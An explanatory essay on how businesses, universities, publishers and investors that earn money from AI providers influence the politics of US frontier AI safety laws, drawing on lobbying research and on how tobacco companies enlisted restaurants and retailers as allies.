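# How businesses, universities, news organisations and developers that earn money from AI companies shape the politics of AI safety regulation

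## Who earns money from AI companies, and which safety laws are in dispute?

An AI provider is a company that develops large AI models and sells access to them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are the best known. Many other organisations get part of their income from these companies. Chipmakers and data-centre owners sell to them, software startups build products on their models, universities and charities take their grants, news publishers license articles to them, and investors own their shares. Since 2024 legislators in several US states and in Congress have proposed laws to keep the most capable models from causing severe harm. Some of the organisations that earn money from AI providers have campaigned for or against these laws, and others have kept quiet. Anyone weighing their testimony needs to consider whether the money explains their positions, because a startup founder or a professor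 may persuade a legislator whom an AI provider's own lobbyist would not.

Safety regulation, a small part of AI law, here means law intended to prevent severe harm from frontier models (the most capable models of their time) through published safety plans, incident reports, outside audits, liability or limits on release. Copyright, privacy and rules on chatbots for children are separate disputes with different supporters and opponents. AI providers disagree with each other about safety regulation, so "the industry's position" is often the position of only some companies. Anthropic (2025) endorsed California's SB 53, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* describes a later split with other technology companies.

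### Allies, lobbyists, associations and front groups

A revenue-dependent ally is an organisation that gets a material part of its income from an industry and takes that industry's side in a policy dispute. Income alone does not make an organisation an ally. The American Federation of Teachers, a US teachers' union, has a $23 million partnership with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train teachers in AI. Yet it has urged schools to avoid chatbots such as ChatGPT in elementary classrooms, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, an issue of a weekly newsletter on AI policy. The definition applies whether the money changed the ally's view or the funder chose a group that already held it.

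A complementor is an independent business whose product adds value to another company's product and relies on it, as an app relies on a phone's operating system. A startup that sells a legal-research tool built on an OpenAI model is a complementor of OpenAI. Unlike a grant recipient, the startup usually pays OpenAI, and it earns its revenue from customers who would leave if the model stopped working.

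A paid lobbyist differs from both of these in arguing for a client under contract, and US federal law generally requires lobbyists to register and name their clients. A trade association speaks jointly for its dues-paying members. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that NetChoice, a technology trade association, objected to the audits in a bipartisan federal bill because they "could risk entrepreneurs' trade secrets and private records". The audits would have applied to developers of frontier models, which most people would not think of as "entrepreneurs".

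A front group presents itself as independent while an undisclosed or obscured sponsor funds and steers it. Anthropic paid for a poll of 1,264 Massachusetts voters on AI safety rules, but MassINC Polling Group's *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models* (2026) names the company as sponsor in the summary of results. Readers can therefore discount the findings because of the sponsorship, which they can't do with a front group until someone reveals the sponsor.

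### The supply chain and the people paid from the side

AI reaches its users through a chain of firms. Chip designers such as Nvidia sell processors. Data-centre builders and cloud companies house the processors, supply power and cooling, and rent out computing time. AI providers use that computing time to train models, then sell access to them. Deployers put a provider's model into their own product or service, and range from two-person startups to multinational consultancies. The people and firms that use the finished product come last. Firms that supply inputs are upstream of the firms that build on them, which are downstream. Nvidia is therefore upstream of OpenAI, and a legal-research startup that uses OpenAI's models is downstream of it.

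Some companies fill more than one role in the chain. Google designs chips, rents out computing, trains models and sells finished products. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run and modify them. A deployer with enough computing power can therefore run such a model without a provider.

Universities, charities, publishers and investors stand beside the chain. Counting them in, dependence on an AI provider takes five forms:

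- Sales to the provider. Anthropic buys computing from what it calls infrastructure partners. Some of these partners also put money into its $65 billion funding round in 2026, as Transformer reported, so they gain from Anthropic's growth both as sellers and as owners.
- Access to the provider's models. Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian technology consultancy, is building products on Anthropic's Claude models for banks, hospitals and public bodies, and giving Claude to 50,000 of its own staff, Anthropic announced.
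- Grants. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit attached to OpenAI, has committed $250 million to work on the economic effects of AI.
- Licence fees. The Associated Press, a news agency, licensed part of its text archive to OpenAI in 2023, and in 2026 OpenAI named it as a partner for live vote counts.
- Shares in the company. Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia led the Anthropic round just mentioned, at a valuation of $900 billion. Anthropic has since listed on the stock market, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, noted, so any pension fund or university endowment can now acquire the same tie.

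### How to gauge dependence

The usual measure of dependence is the share of an organisation's income that comes from one provider. CoreWeave, which rents out computing capacity, disclosed in its 2025 share prospectus that Microsoft accounted for 62 per cent of its 2024 revenue. Few organisations publish such clear figures. The teachers' union's $23 million is hard to interpret without the union's total budget, the number of years the money covers and the split between the three companies. For a complementor, the income share is zero because the provider pays it nothing, so a better measure of its dependence is the share of its sales that it would lose without the model.

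That in turn depends on how easily it can switch. A startup whose software sends text to one company's model can often use another company's model after some rewriting and new testing. A data-centre owner with a building fitted out for a single tenant has far fewer options. Switching is hardest for organisations that rely on something only one company has, such as security teams using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model it had not released generally. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic gave roughly 50 partners access to the model to look for security flaws in critical software, and Transformer reported that they found more than 10,000 severe vulnerabilities.

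A provider may also be able to retaliate against an organisation that depends on it by cutting off access, raising prices, letting a contract lapse, turning down the next grant application or launching a rival product. The organisation can become careful about what it says in public even if the provider never does or threatens any of this. But an organisation can earn a large share of its income from AI companies and still have a strong bargaining position. A chipmaker whose products every provider wants, for example, has little to fear from any one of them.

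Legislators face the same measurement problem. *Senate No. 3224* (2026), an amendment in the Massachusetts Senate, would require AI providers to hire evaluators to check their models. It forbids an evaluator any "financial, operational or management dependence" on the developer, but allows the developer to pay the evaluator at market rates if no other funding exists and the payment does not depend on the findings. The evaluator must also certify its sources of funding for the job and its other recent work for the same developer. These rules are consistent only if an evaluator can be paid by a developer without being dependent on it, which seems right, but the text sets no percentage at which payment becomes dependence.

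### The laws in dispute

Most of the state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and they put the heaviest duties on a "large frontier developer" with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They target catastrophic risk, which California and Illinois define as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. New York sets the threshold at 100 people, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a law-firm comparison of the three states.

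- California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. It would have made developers liable for critical harms and required a "full shutdown" capability, and cloud companies would have had to monitor their customers' AI development, as Phillips-Robins and Singer (2025), in *The State of State AI Law*, explain.
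- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, follows the template. Large developers must publish a safety framework and a summary of their risk assessments for each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers.
- New York's RAISE Act originally barred releases that posed an "unreasonable" risk of disaster. Governor Kathy Hochul pushed for a version closer to SB 53, as Hashim, in *We’re in the dumbest timeline*, reported. The law now covers much the same companies as California's, with a 72-hour deadline for incident reports.
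- The Illinois audit law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, adds a yearly independent audit for large developers from 2028. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, and the developer must publish a redacted copy. Fines run to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.
- The Massachusetts evaluator proposal would go further for the same large developers. Besides an annual audit of compliance, it would require an independent evaluation of the models themselves at least every 120 days. The state senate passed a wider economic package with AI safety rules in July 2026, and in August AIM (2026), the state's main employers' association, still listed the package as awaiting approval.

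Congress could preempt all of these laws by passing a federal law on the same subject that overrides them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in the summer of 2025 against a moratorium on state AI regulation, but similar proposals followed. A June 2026 draft called the Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws on model development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. *US Federal*, by the law firm DLA Piper, concluded that the clause could override all three state frontier laws while sparing laws of general application. A Senate draft in September combined an override of state laws with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Two days later, twenty organisations, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), wrote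 to Senate leaders to ask for binding federal standards that would leave states free to go further.

By December 2026 the main bills in Congress had dropped the override. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three of them. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have someone other than the developer evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would displace stronger state laws.

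- The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, relies on independent verification organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, is a licensing regime. A developer of an advanced model would need approval before releasing it.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

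### Who is actually covered

The Illinois law places no obligations on a university department with an OpenAI grant, a newspaper with a licensing deal or a startup that runs on Claude. The Massachusetts Senate's *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (2025), an earlier bill based on the Californian template, shows how such laws are drafted. It defines a "frontier developer" as someone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, the required computing power for it. This excludes a company that only sends requests to somebody else's model. A company that adapts an existing model with a little extra training would, on the natural reading, fall far short of the computing threshold. Only a handful of models exceed that threshold, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and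 Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, though the law firm cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

There are exceptions. SB 1047 would have put duties directly on cloud companies. Under the Californian template, a developer with low revenue but a very large model still has to publish basic information about the model and report incidents. These exceptions cover few firms, and most dependent organisations are far from being among them.

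Yet groups representing businesses that the laws don't cover have opposed them, sometimes when the companies they do cover did not. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the Illinois bill, while several technology trade associations and the American Innovators Network, which is backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, opposed it. Why would businesses oppose a rule that binds only their suppliers, when those suppliers accept it?

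Self-interest could still explain the opposition. A deployer loses sales if a regulator delays the model it builds on, and it may pay more if the provider passes on the cost of compliance. It also risks losing access to a model altogether. In 2026 the US government issued an export-control directive to suspend all access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A small developer might also expect the thresholds to fall, or its own models to cross them. If these worries drive the opposition, it should be strong against licensing and shutdown powers and mild against a yearly audit of another company's paperwork. If dependence on a particular company drives it, organisations' positions should instead match that company's, and those that rely on Anthropic should be friendlier to audits than those that rely on a provider opposed to them. This comparison is hard to make because many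 firms buy from several providers.

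## When does a dependent business side with its supplier, and when does it turn against it?

A business shares some interests with a supplier it depends on, but their other interests conflict. Both lose if the product stops working or if customers stop trusting it. But they compete over how to divide the money that the product earns, and a supplier with few rivals can raise its prices, change its terms or copy the business's best idea. Whether the business sides with the supplier over a new law should therefore depend on which of these interests the law affects. *Business Power in Digital Capitalism* (Kemmerling, 2024), a doctoral dissertation in political science, develops this idea into a theory of digital markets and tests it on US lobbying records.

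### Two logics of dependence

Under what Kemmerling calls the exploitative-dependency logic, firms disagree about regulation because one controls what the other needs. Upstream firms own the data, software, cloud computing or marketplace, and they prefer to settle the terms of access by private contract, where they have more bargaining power. Downstream firms therefore want the state to step in. A merchant who sells through Amazon, for example, gains from a rule that stops Amazon from favouring its own goods. The disagreement should grow as the gap in control widens and as the upstream firm uses its position to take a larger share of the profit.

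Under the community-of-fate logic, dependent businesses side with their supplier against laws that impose costs on everyone in the system. Strict limits on targeted advertising, for example, would hurt both Google, which sells the advertisements, and the small shops that use them to reach customers cheaply. Kemmerling expected such alliances in cybersecurity, innovation, and privacy and advertising policy. He expected conflict over competition, online content and relations between platforms and the businesses that use them.

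AI safety law doesn't fit neatly under either logic. Kemmerling points out that governments tend to put duties on whoever controls the bottleneck. The Illinois audit law does this. According to the theory, a startup has no reason to join its provider in opposing such a law until the startup itself faces costs, delays or a loss of access as a result. It does have a reason to support rules that limit the provider's power over it, such as a required notice period before the provider withdraws a model.

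An AI provider and the businesses that depend on it may also want different things from competition policy. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes the conventional view among economists that more competition between downstream firms lowers their profits and raises the upstream firm's, because the upstream firm sells more. If so, an AI provider would probably favour rules that make it easy to start a business on its model, while an established deployer may prefer rules that make it hard. Even a compliance burden on deployers could benefit one large enough to bear it.

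### What the lobbying records and hearings show

Kemmerling used three methods because he considered each imperfect alone. The largest analysis covers 680 firms and 4,534 bills in Congress. He compared 185,174 pairs of firms that had lobbied on the same bill and recorded whether the two had reported the same issues and hired the same lobbyists. A lobbying agency is very unlikely to represent both sides of a bill, so he treated a shared agency as a sign of a shared position. He used regressions to estimate how the odds of an overlap changed when one firm depended on the other. Because each firm appears in many pairs, he checked the estimates against 1,000 random reshufflings of the data.

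Dependence on a platform lowered the odds of overlap by about 17 per cent, as the exploitative-dependency logic predicts. The effect varied with the difference in the two firms' markups (how far their prices exceed their production costs), which was the study's measure of market power. Dependence made almost no difference where the markups were similar, but lowered the odds by 95.5 per cent at the widest gap in the data. This suggests that firms turn against a supplier mainly when it can exploit them. The study found little support for the community-of-fate logic. On bills in the policy areas where platforms and their dependants were expected to unite, the effect of dependence did not differ reliably from its effect elsewhere.

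For the second method, he ran 1,707 statements from 174 congressional hearings through a topic model, a program that sorts sentences by subject, and compared how businesses and platforms spoke about each subject. This method gave both logics more support. Businesses and platforms spoke most alike about policies that affect the whole system, and least alike about competition and other disputes between them, although results varied widely within both groups.

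The third method was a close reading of selected hearings. At a 2019 hearing of the House Small Business Committee, one witness said that if Amazon suspended their company's account, "we go bust and we go bust fast", and asked for "narrow legislation" on specific problems. At the same hearing, Jake Ward of the Connected Commerce Council, which spoke for small businesses, warned Congress about the "unintended consequences of overreacting". Some witnesses wanted rules against abuse by platforms but did not want rules that would damage the platforms they sold through.

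Kemmerling concludes that every method supports the exploitative-dependency logic, while the community-of-fate logic appears in the testimony but not in the regressions. He attributes this difference to measurement error, because he sorted whole bills by policy area, and a single bill can contain one clause that burdens everybody and another that restrains only the platform. (*Business Preferences in Digital Capitalism*, the abstract of a conference version, presents both logics as findings without mentioning the difference.)

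Hearings on sales tax show that the policy area alone doesn't predict whether sellers will side with their platform. eBay and its small sellers agreed that collecting tax for other states would keep newcomers out of online selling. Amazon had taken a similar view in 2001, but by 2006 it supported the tax because it could offer collection as a service to sellers. Small sellers objected to the cost and to being locked in.

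The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fully account for the regression results. Sorting bills badly would normally make a real pattern harder to detect, whereas one result conflicts with the theory. The effect of dependence disappeared on bills about competition, content and platform–business relations, where Kemmerling expected it to divide firms most.

The evidence for Kemmerling's main finding is also weaker than his conclusion suggests. In an appendix table, he counts two firms as alike if they lobbied on the same issues, whether or not they shared a lobbyist. On that measure, dependence raises the odds of overlap by about 7 per cent. So dependent firms care about the same parts of a bill as platforms do, and the evidence that they disagree is that they hire different lobbyists. They may do that because they disagree, or because a retailer and a software giant would use different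 agencies anyway. Kemmerling also coded firms in every sector as dependent on Amazon, Apple, Alphabet, Microsoft and Oracle, so his measure of dependence partly reflects whether one of the two firms is a technology giant.

The testimony has other weaknesses. Several witnesses for downstream firms came from trade associations. Kemmerling quoted only associations that specifically represent such firms, which reduces the risk that large members' views displaced those of small ones, but a platform could still have been funding the association. No complementors testified at the advertising hearings, where a shared fate should be easiest to see, so he relied there on platforms and on business associations' public statements. He also warns that weaker firms may keep quiet for fear of retaliation, which would make businesses look more united than they are.

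There is moderate evidence that dependence divides firms and weak evidence that a shared threat unites them. None of this evidence comes from AI safety bills, and the regressions leave out most startups because the financial data cover only listed companies.

Non-profit groups seem to choose sides in a similar way. In *Of Activists and Platforms*, Heermann analysed four European Union consultations on data protection, online content and internet traffic. Digital-rights groups agreed with platforms when a rule would restrict what people can do online, but disagreed when it would limit the platforms' own power. This pattern could arise even if no group took a platform's money, so a shared position alone doesn't show that a payment caused it.

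### Users as allies

Platforms can also have political influence because large numbers of consumers reach goods, services or information through them, which Culpepper and Thelen (2019) call platform power in *Are We All Amazon Primed?* This differs from lobbying and from the threat to invest elsewhere. Politicians hold back from regulating because they expect voters to be angry if a law takes away something they use every day, so the company may not have to do anything.

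Sometimes the company does organise its users. When US cities proposed rules it opposed, Uber often added a tab to its app that let riders send an objection to the city government. It presented the dispute as consumer choice against a taxi monopoly, and often won. In Denmark, taxi companies and unions made the dispute about tax evasion by drivers. The country's largest union paid for comic videos that showed Uber undermining the welfare state, and they drew over 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people.

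Culpepper and Thelen infer that the alliance breaks in two situations. The first is when an issue sets users' interests directly against the company's, as when Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that US intelligence had been collecting data through the big platforms. European privacy law became stricter afterwards. The second is when people start to think as citizens and taxpayers rather than as shoppers, as the Danes did.

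Where the users vote and who makes the decision also matter. Airbnb's customers mostly live outside the cities they visit, so mayors have felt freer to regulate Airbnb than Uber. Facebook spent $45 million on a campaign for Free Basics, its free but restricted internet service in India, and urged users to write to the telecoms regulator. The regulator, which didn't face elections, ruled against the service in 2016. Culpepper and Thelen call their article mainly conceptual and chose these cases to illustrate its idea, so the cases can't show how often platform power decides an outcome.

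AI providers with popular chatbots might expect similar help from their users against a law that would ban or delay their products, but they should expect much less against an audit requirement. Culpepper and Thelen accept that consumers have no reason to oppose a rule that doesn't make a product less convenient, and warnings about mass casualties appeal to people as citizens rather than as consumers. A provider fighting an audit law may therefore find small businesses more useful as witnesses than its own users.

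### Why small stakes rarely produce action

A business may do nothing to oppose a law that would hurt it. Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that in a large group "rational, self-interested individuals will not act to achieve their common or group interests" unless someone coerces them or rewards them separately. If a lobbying campaign defeats a costly law, every firm in the industry benefits, including those that contributed nothing, so each firm does best by leaving the work to others.

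Olson gave three reasons why larger groups find it harder to act together. Each member receives a smaller share of the benefit. One member, or a handful, is less likely to gain enough to pay for the campaign themselves. And finding the members, reaching an agreement and running an organisation costs more. He called a group "privileged" if at least one member would gain enough to pay the whole cost alone, and "latent" if it is so large that nobody notices whether any one member helps. The largest AI providers probably form a privileged group, since a single company with billions of dollars at stake can afford its own lobbyists. The thousands of businesses that use their models are a latent group.

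Yet some large groups do have powerful lobbies. Olson explained these lobbies as by-products of organisations that people join for other reasons. Farmers joined for the services of a co-operative, and workers joined because the union had made membership a condition of the job. A startup might likewise join an association for training, discounts or introductions to investors, and its dues would help pay for lobbying it never asked for. Olson noted that members may stay even when they dislike the leaders' political positions, because they still want the other benefits. An association's stance on a safety bill is therefore weak evidence of what its members think.

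Olson's argument implies that when many small firms with little at stake turn up at a legislature, someone else has probably paid to organise them, perhaps an association, an investor or an AI provider. But the argument assumes self-interest, and Olson considered it of little use for religious and philanthropic groups. It also fails for founders who testify out of conviction or because they enjoy the attention.

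### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a software firm earns $10 million a year and pays an AI provider $2 million of that for access to a model. A new safety law requires the provider to undergo a yearly audit, and the provider raises its prices by 0.5 per cent to cover the cost. The firm now pays $10,000 more a year, or 0.1 per cent of its revenue. The actual increase would probably be smaller, because a provider with $10 billion in sales would collect $50 million a year from a 0.5 per cent rise, which seems far more than a compliance audit would cost.

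Suppose testifying against the law would cost the founder $3,000 in travel and lost work, and would have a one in a hundred chance of defeating it. The expected saving would be $100 a year, or $1,000 over ten years, which is less than the cost of testifying.

A delay is a bigger threat. Suppose the firm expects the provider's next model to add $1 million a year to its sales, and the law holds the model back for three months. The firm loses $250,000 in sales, or $200,000 after subtracting the fifth that it would have paid the provider. That is 20 times the yearly audit charge, so even a 5 per cent chance of such a delay would cost the firm as much on average as the charge does in a year, $10,000. The founder's view of the law may therefore depend mostly on a guess about how regulators will behave. It also depends on the firm's rivals. Customers may buy three months later if the rivals are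 all waiting for the same model, but rivals that use another provider with no delay may take those customers for good.

The firm's interests conflict with its provider's over liability. Suppose the firm's product has a one in a thousand chance each year of causing $20 million in damage. If the law makes deployers liable, the average cost to the firm is $20,000 a year, but a $20 million claim would be twice its annual revenue and would probably bankrupt it. If the law makes providers liable, the provider might raise its prices by 1 per cent to cover the risk, which would also cost the firm $20,000 a year. The firm should still much prefer provider liability, because it can survive a predictable bill.

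| Rule | Effect on the firm | Firm's likely position | Provider's likely position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly audit of the provider | $10,000 a year | Indifferent | Acceptance or mild opposition |
| Three-month delay to a new model | Up to $200,000, once | Opposed | Opposed |
| Liability on deployers | $20,000 a year on average, and a small risk of bankruptcy | Strongly opposed | In favour, unless it scares off customers |
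| Liability on providers | About $20,000 a year in higher prices | In favour | Strongly opposed |

The prediction in the last row depends on the contract. If the provider can write terms that shift liability back to the firm, or can refuse to serve customers in risky trades, the firm loses most of the benefit and may oppose the rule. The prediction is also less clear for companies that modify another company's model, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further for a particular use). *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) calls these companies downstream developers. After a harmful incident, the downstream developer and the original developer could each blame the other's training, and a law that made "the developer" liable might apply to both.

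### What could explain opposition when the stake is tiny?

Technology associations opposed the Illinois audit law even though OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The law resembles the first row of the table, so neither the direct cost nor loyalty to those two companies explains the opposition. At least five other explanations are possible, and each implies something different about who will object and when they will stop.

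- Fear of later extension. Firms may expect lower thresholds later, or new duties for deployers. Opposition should then be strongest among firms that train or fine-tune models, and weak among those that only send requests to someone else's. It should fall if the bill exempts deployers explicitly and fixes its thresholds in the statute, and rise if an agency can change them.
- Loss of open-weight models. A developer that is liable for what strangers do with its published model may stop publishing. Firms that run open-weight models on their own computers would lose most, including some that pay no AI provider anything. Firms that use such a model as a fallback would lose bargaining power over their main supplier. They should oppose limits on release and liability for other people's modifications, and drop their opposition if the bill protects open release. In this case the motive is to avoid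 dependence on a provider.
- Investors' wishes. A startup may follow the fund that owns part of it and may finance its next round. Companies with the same investor should then take the same position whichever model they use, while similar companies without that investor stay silent or disagree. Their statements should come at about the same time as the investor's own campaign.
- Subsidised participation. Someone pays for the travel, drafts the letters or runs the association. Firms with almost nothing at stake should then appear in numbers, often with similar wording, and disappear when the funding ends. They should be most visible on the bills that matter most to the sponsor, even where other bills would cost the firms more.
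- Sincere belief. Founders may think that regulation slows useful technology or that the risks are exaggerated. They should have held this view before any money arrived and should keep it after changing supplier or investor. They should also apply it to rules that would benefit them, such as liability for providers. People with similar politics and no commercial stake should agree with them.

Several of these can be true of the same person. A founder who has always disliked regulation may testify only because an association paid for the trip. The payment then explains why the founder testified, but not why the founder holds that opinion. To tell whether the money also changed the opinion, a researcher would need to know what the founder thought before the payment, or what similar founders who were never paid think.

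## How did tobacco and gambling companies enlist the businesses that lived off them?

Tobacco companies organised and paid for much of the business opposition to smoking bans. Lawsuits in the United States later forced them to release internal documents, which show who paid whom and what the money was for. The gambling industry has released nothing comparable, but its disputes show more clearly why an ally may withdraw its support.

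### Restaurants and smoke-free laws

Restaurants and bars never got much of their income from tobacco companies. In an internal document, Philip Morris called the hospitality industry "our greatest potential ally" but "not necessarily a natural partner", because most of these venues did not sell its products. In 1993 one of the company's analysts estimated that manufacturers would lose more than $1 billion a year in profit if smokers had three to five fewer cigarettes a day. A restaurant would lose money from a smoking ban only if smokers stayed away and nobody took their tables. Philip Morris therefore spent years telling owners that this would happen. It offered "accommodation", meaning smoking sections and better ventilation, as an alternative to a ban.

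The tobacco industry first used a restaurant group as a front in Beverly Hills, California, in 1987. The city council had given first approval to a ban on smoking in restaurants with little opposition, but by the final vote a new Beverly Hills Restaurant Association was fighting it. A public relations firm had created the association for the industry, and nobody disclosed this. The council passed the ban anyway. The association spent the next few months claiming that trade had fallen by 30 per cent, and the council then allowed smoking sections again. Sales tax records later showed no fall in trade.

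In Pittsburgh in 1989, Philip Morris paid for 50 billboards and advertisements in nearly all the local publications to promote accommodation and the businesses that offered it. It recruited about 100 restaurants at a total cost of $2 million to $4 million, or $20,000 to $40,000 each. Few owners would have spent that much of their own money on a smoking law. As Olson's argument about large groups would predict, the company with the most at stake paid for the organising.

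Philip Morris also funded associations that already existed. In the United States, the tobacco industry funded and worked with more than 65 hospitality groups. In 1994 Philip Morris paid $200,000 to HORECA, an international association of hotels, restaurants and cafés. It also contributed $20,000 to a position paper by HOTREC, which lobbied European institutions for 12 national associations. To avoid being linked to tobacco, HOTREC asked the company to keep its own name off the material or to pay through its food business, Kraft Jacobs Suchard. A later worldwide programme ran in the name of an international hotel association, but Philip Morris's regulatory affairs department planned and paid for it, according to *The so-called "Spanish model"*, a study of the company's campaigns in Europe and Latin America.

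Restaurateurs were useful to tobacco companies because they could oppose smoking bans on economic grounds. "We are not fighting it from a health standpoint," a lobbyist for the Maryland Restaurant Association, which made an economic case, said in Governing's *Secondhand Spokesmen*. The magazine argued that supporters of smoking bans lost their strongest advantages when tobacco companies stayed in the background and the debate moved away from health.

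Tobacco companies and the Massachusetts Restaurant Association worked together for more than 20 years. *Strange bedfellows* (Ritch and Begay, 2001) found that the companies supplied resources and the association mobilised its members against state and local smoking laws. It concluded that the association's opposition to every such ban reflected this relationship. The documents it draws on establish that the two collaborated, but can't show what the association would have done otherwise.

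Restaurant associations elsewhere took the other side, which suggests the industry's support mattered. The California Restaurant Association backed a statewide ban, largely because it feared workers exposed to smoke would sue its members. Tobacco companies responded by creating other restaurant and tavern groups in the state. *Political dynamics promoting the incremental regulation of secondhand smoke* reports that a representative of a restaurant association in New South Wales complained to its researchers about how much influence pubs and clubs had over smoking law.

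According to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, one tobacco company said it saw nothing wrong with seeking support from businesses that "might share the same concerns". That is a fair defence if the businesses do share the concerns and the public knows who is paying, which it did not in Beverly Hills. Whether restaurants had good reason for concern depends on how smoking bans affected their trade.

### Did smoking bans cost restaurants money?

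By August 2002, at least 97 studies in English had estimated how smoking bans affected hospitality businesses. The tobacco industry had supported 31 of them, and 29 of those predicted or reported losses. None of the 60 independently funded studies did. The remaining six, whose funding was unknown, all predicted or reported losses.

A sponsor's interest doesn't make a study wrong, so the quality of the studies matters more. A strong study uses objective data, such as tax receipts or employment figures. It also covers several years before the ban and the whole period after it, allows for trends and random variation, and takes account of the wider economy. Twenty-one studies met all four standards. Of these, four found a gain and none found a loss. No industry-supported study met all four, and 26 of the 31 met none, which means they relied on things like owners' guesses about their own sales.

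The people who made this comparison also had an interest, since they worked with a tobacco-control centre funded by a health foundation. But one of the three raters classified the studies without knowing who had paid for them, and the three disagreed about the conclusion of only one study.

Later research supports this result for the average restaurant. Cornelsen, McGowan and colleagues (2014), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the economic impact of smoking bans*, combined 39 studies of bars and restaurants and found no link between bans and total sales or employment. Results differed between types of business, but the differences roughly cancelled out.

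Casinos had more reason to worry about smoking bans. *State of the evidence on economic impacts of smoke-free policies* (Nian, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) covered 37 publications on hotels, casinos and other tourist businesses. Of these, 28 reported neutral or positive effects, five mixed effects and four losses. The review left out work funded by the tobacco industry, so it may have missed some reports of losses. In the Australian state of Victoria, revenue from gaming machines fell significantly after a smoking ban, though it began to recover after four months. In Illinois, casino admissions fell in the first quarter after a ban, but 18 years of data showed no significant long-term loss.

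A restaurant could also lose customers if the next town still allowed smoking. The manager of a restaurant in Abington, Massachusetts, told the Sun Journal, a newspaper in Maine, that business fell by about 15 per cent after the town introduced its own ban. He welcomed the statewide ban that followed because it created "an even playing field". The 15 per cent figure is one manager's estimate, the kind of evidence the better studies avoid, but his reasoning is sound. An owner with this problem had reason to want a wider ban, but the restaurant associations were fighting both local and state bans.

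Most restaurateurs who opposed smoking bans were therefore probably misled about their own interests. Associations they trusted had repeatedly told them that bans would reduce their trade, though one of Philip Morris's own lobbyists had reported that this was untrue. But accommodation gave some of them a new and real interest in opposing bans, because an owner who had bought an expensive ventilation system so that customers could smoke would lose much of its benefit if the state then banned smoking.

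### Shopkeepers and plain packaging

Shopkeepers depended on tobacco. The Tobacco Retailers Alliance, a British group, told its members that tobacco made up about a third of turnover for many of them. Manufacturers also paid shops to display their brands, and shops earned more from some brands than from others, according to *Tobacco industry arguments, strategies and tactics*, a book chapter on plain packaging by supporters of the policy. If plain packaging discouraged smoking or led smokers to switch to cheaper brands, retailers and manufacturers would both lose money.

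Australia announced in April 2010 that it would require plain tobacco packs with large health warnings. During the federal election campaign that August, a new group called the Alliance of Australian Retailers ran national advertisements against the plan. In the advertisements, worried shopkeepers said that plain packaging wouldn't work and would damage their businesses. If plain packaging didn't reduce smoking, it could damage shops only in some other way, such as by slowing service. The Alliance commissioned two reports from Deloitte, a consultancy, which predicted that it would slow service.

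Three tobacco manufacturers had paid about A$5.4 million for the campaign, according to leaked documents cited in *Alliance of Australian Retailers*, a page on the industry-monitoring website Tobacco Tactics. British American Tobacco contributed A$2.2 million, Philip Morris A$2.16 million and Imperial Tobacco A$1.08 million. The manufacturers had also approved who would give interviews, managed the lobbying strategy and hired the public relations firm that ran the campaign. In one email, a Philip Morris manager asked the firm which messages the company would deliver "in its own voice" and which it would leave to third parties.

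How much of this was secret is less clear than accounts of the scandal suggest. Tobacco Tactics says the Alliance hid its industry ties when it launched. But Philip Morris confirmed at the time that the industry was backing the campaign, according to International Business Times' *Philip Morris backs ad blitz against Labor’s tobacco packaging plan*, and the Alliance's website named all three sponsors by 7 August. The September leak added evidence that the tobacco companies controlled the campaign. Mike Daube, an Australian health campaigner, said that Philip Morris had "developed, masterminded and run" it with the other two companies, according to Otago Daily Times' *Leaks reveal over $6m spent on tobacco front group*. The Alliance fits the definition of a front group because it obscured who controlled it, even though anyone who looked could have found out who funded it.

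The coalition had started to break up before the leak. Coles, a supermarket chain that chaired the board of the convenience stores' association, forced the association to leave the campaign within days of its launch. Woolworths, a rival chain, quit the association and demanded its A$15,000 membership fee back, according to Tobacco in Australia, an online reference work. Large supermarkets sell thousands of other products, so they probably had less to lose from plain packaging than from angry customers. Sheryle Moon, who ran the association, had been the campaign's spokeswoman and had said on television that she wished her son would stop smoking. Crikey's *smoking kills says big tobacco on hacked plain packaging campaign site* (2010) reported that, after leaving, she still called plain packaging "another impost on retailers". She said her association cared more about counterfeit tobacco.

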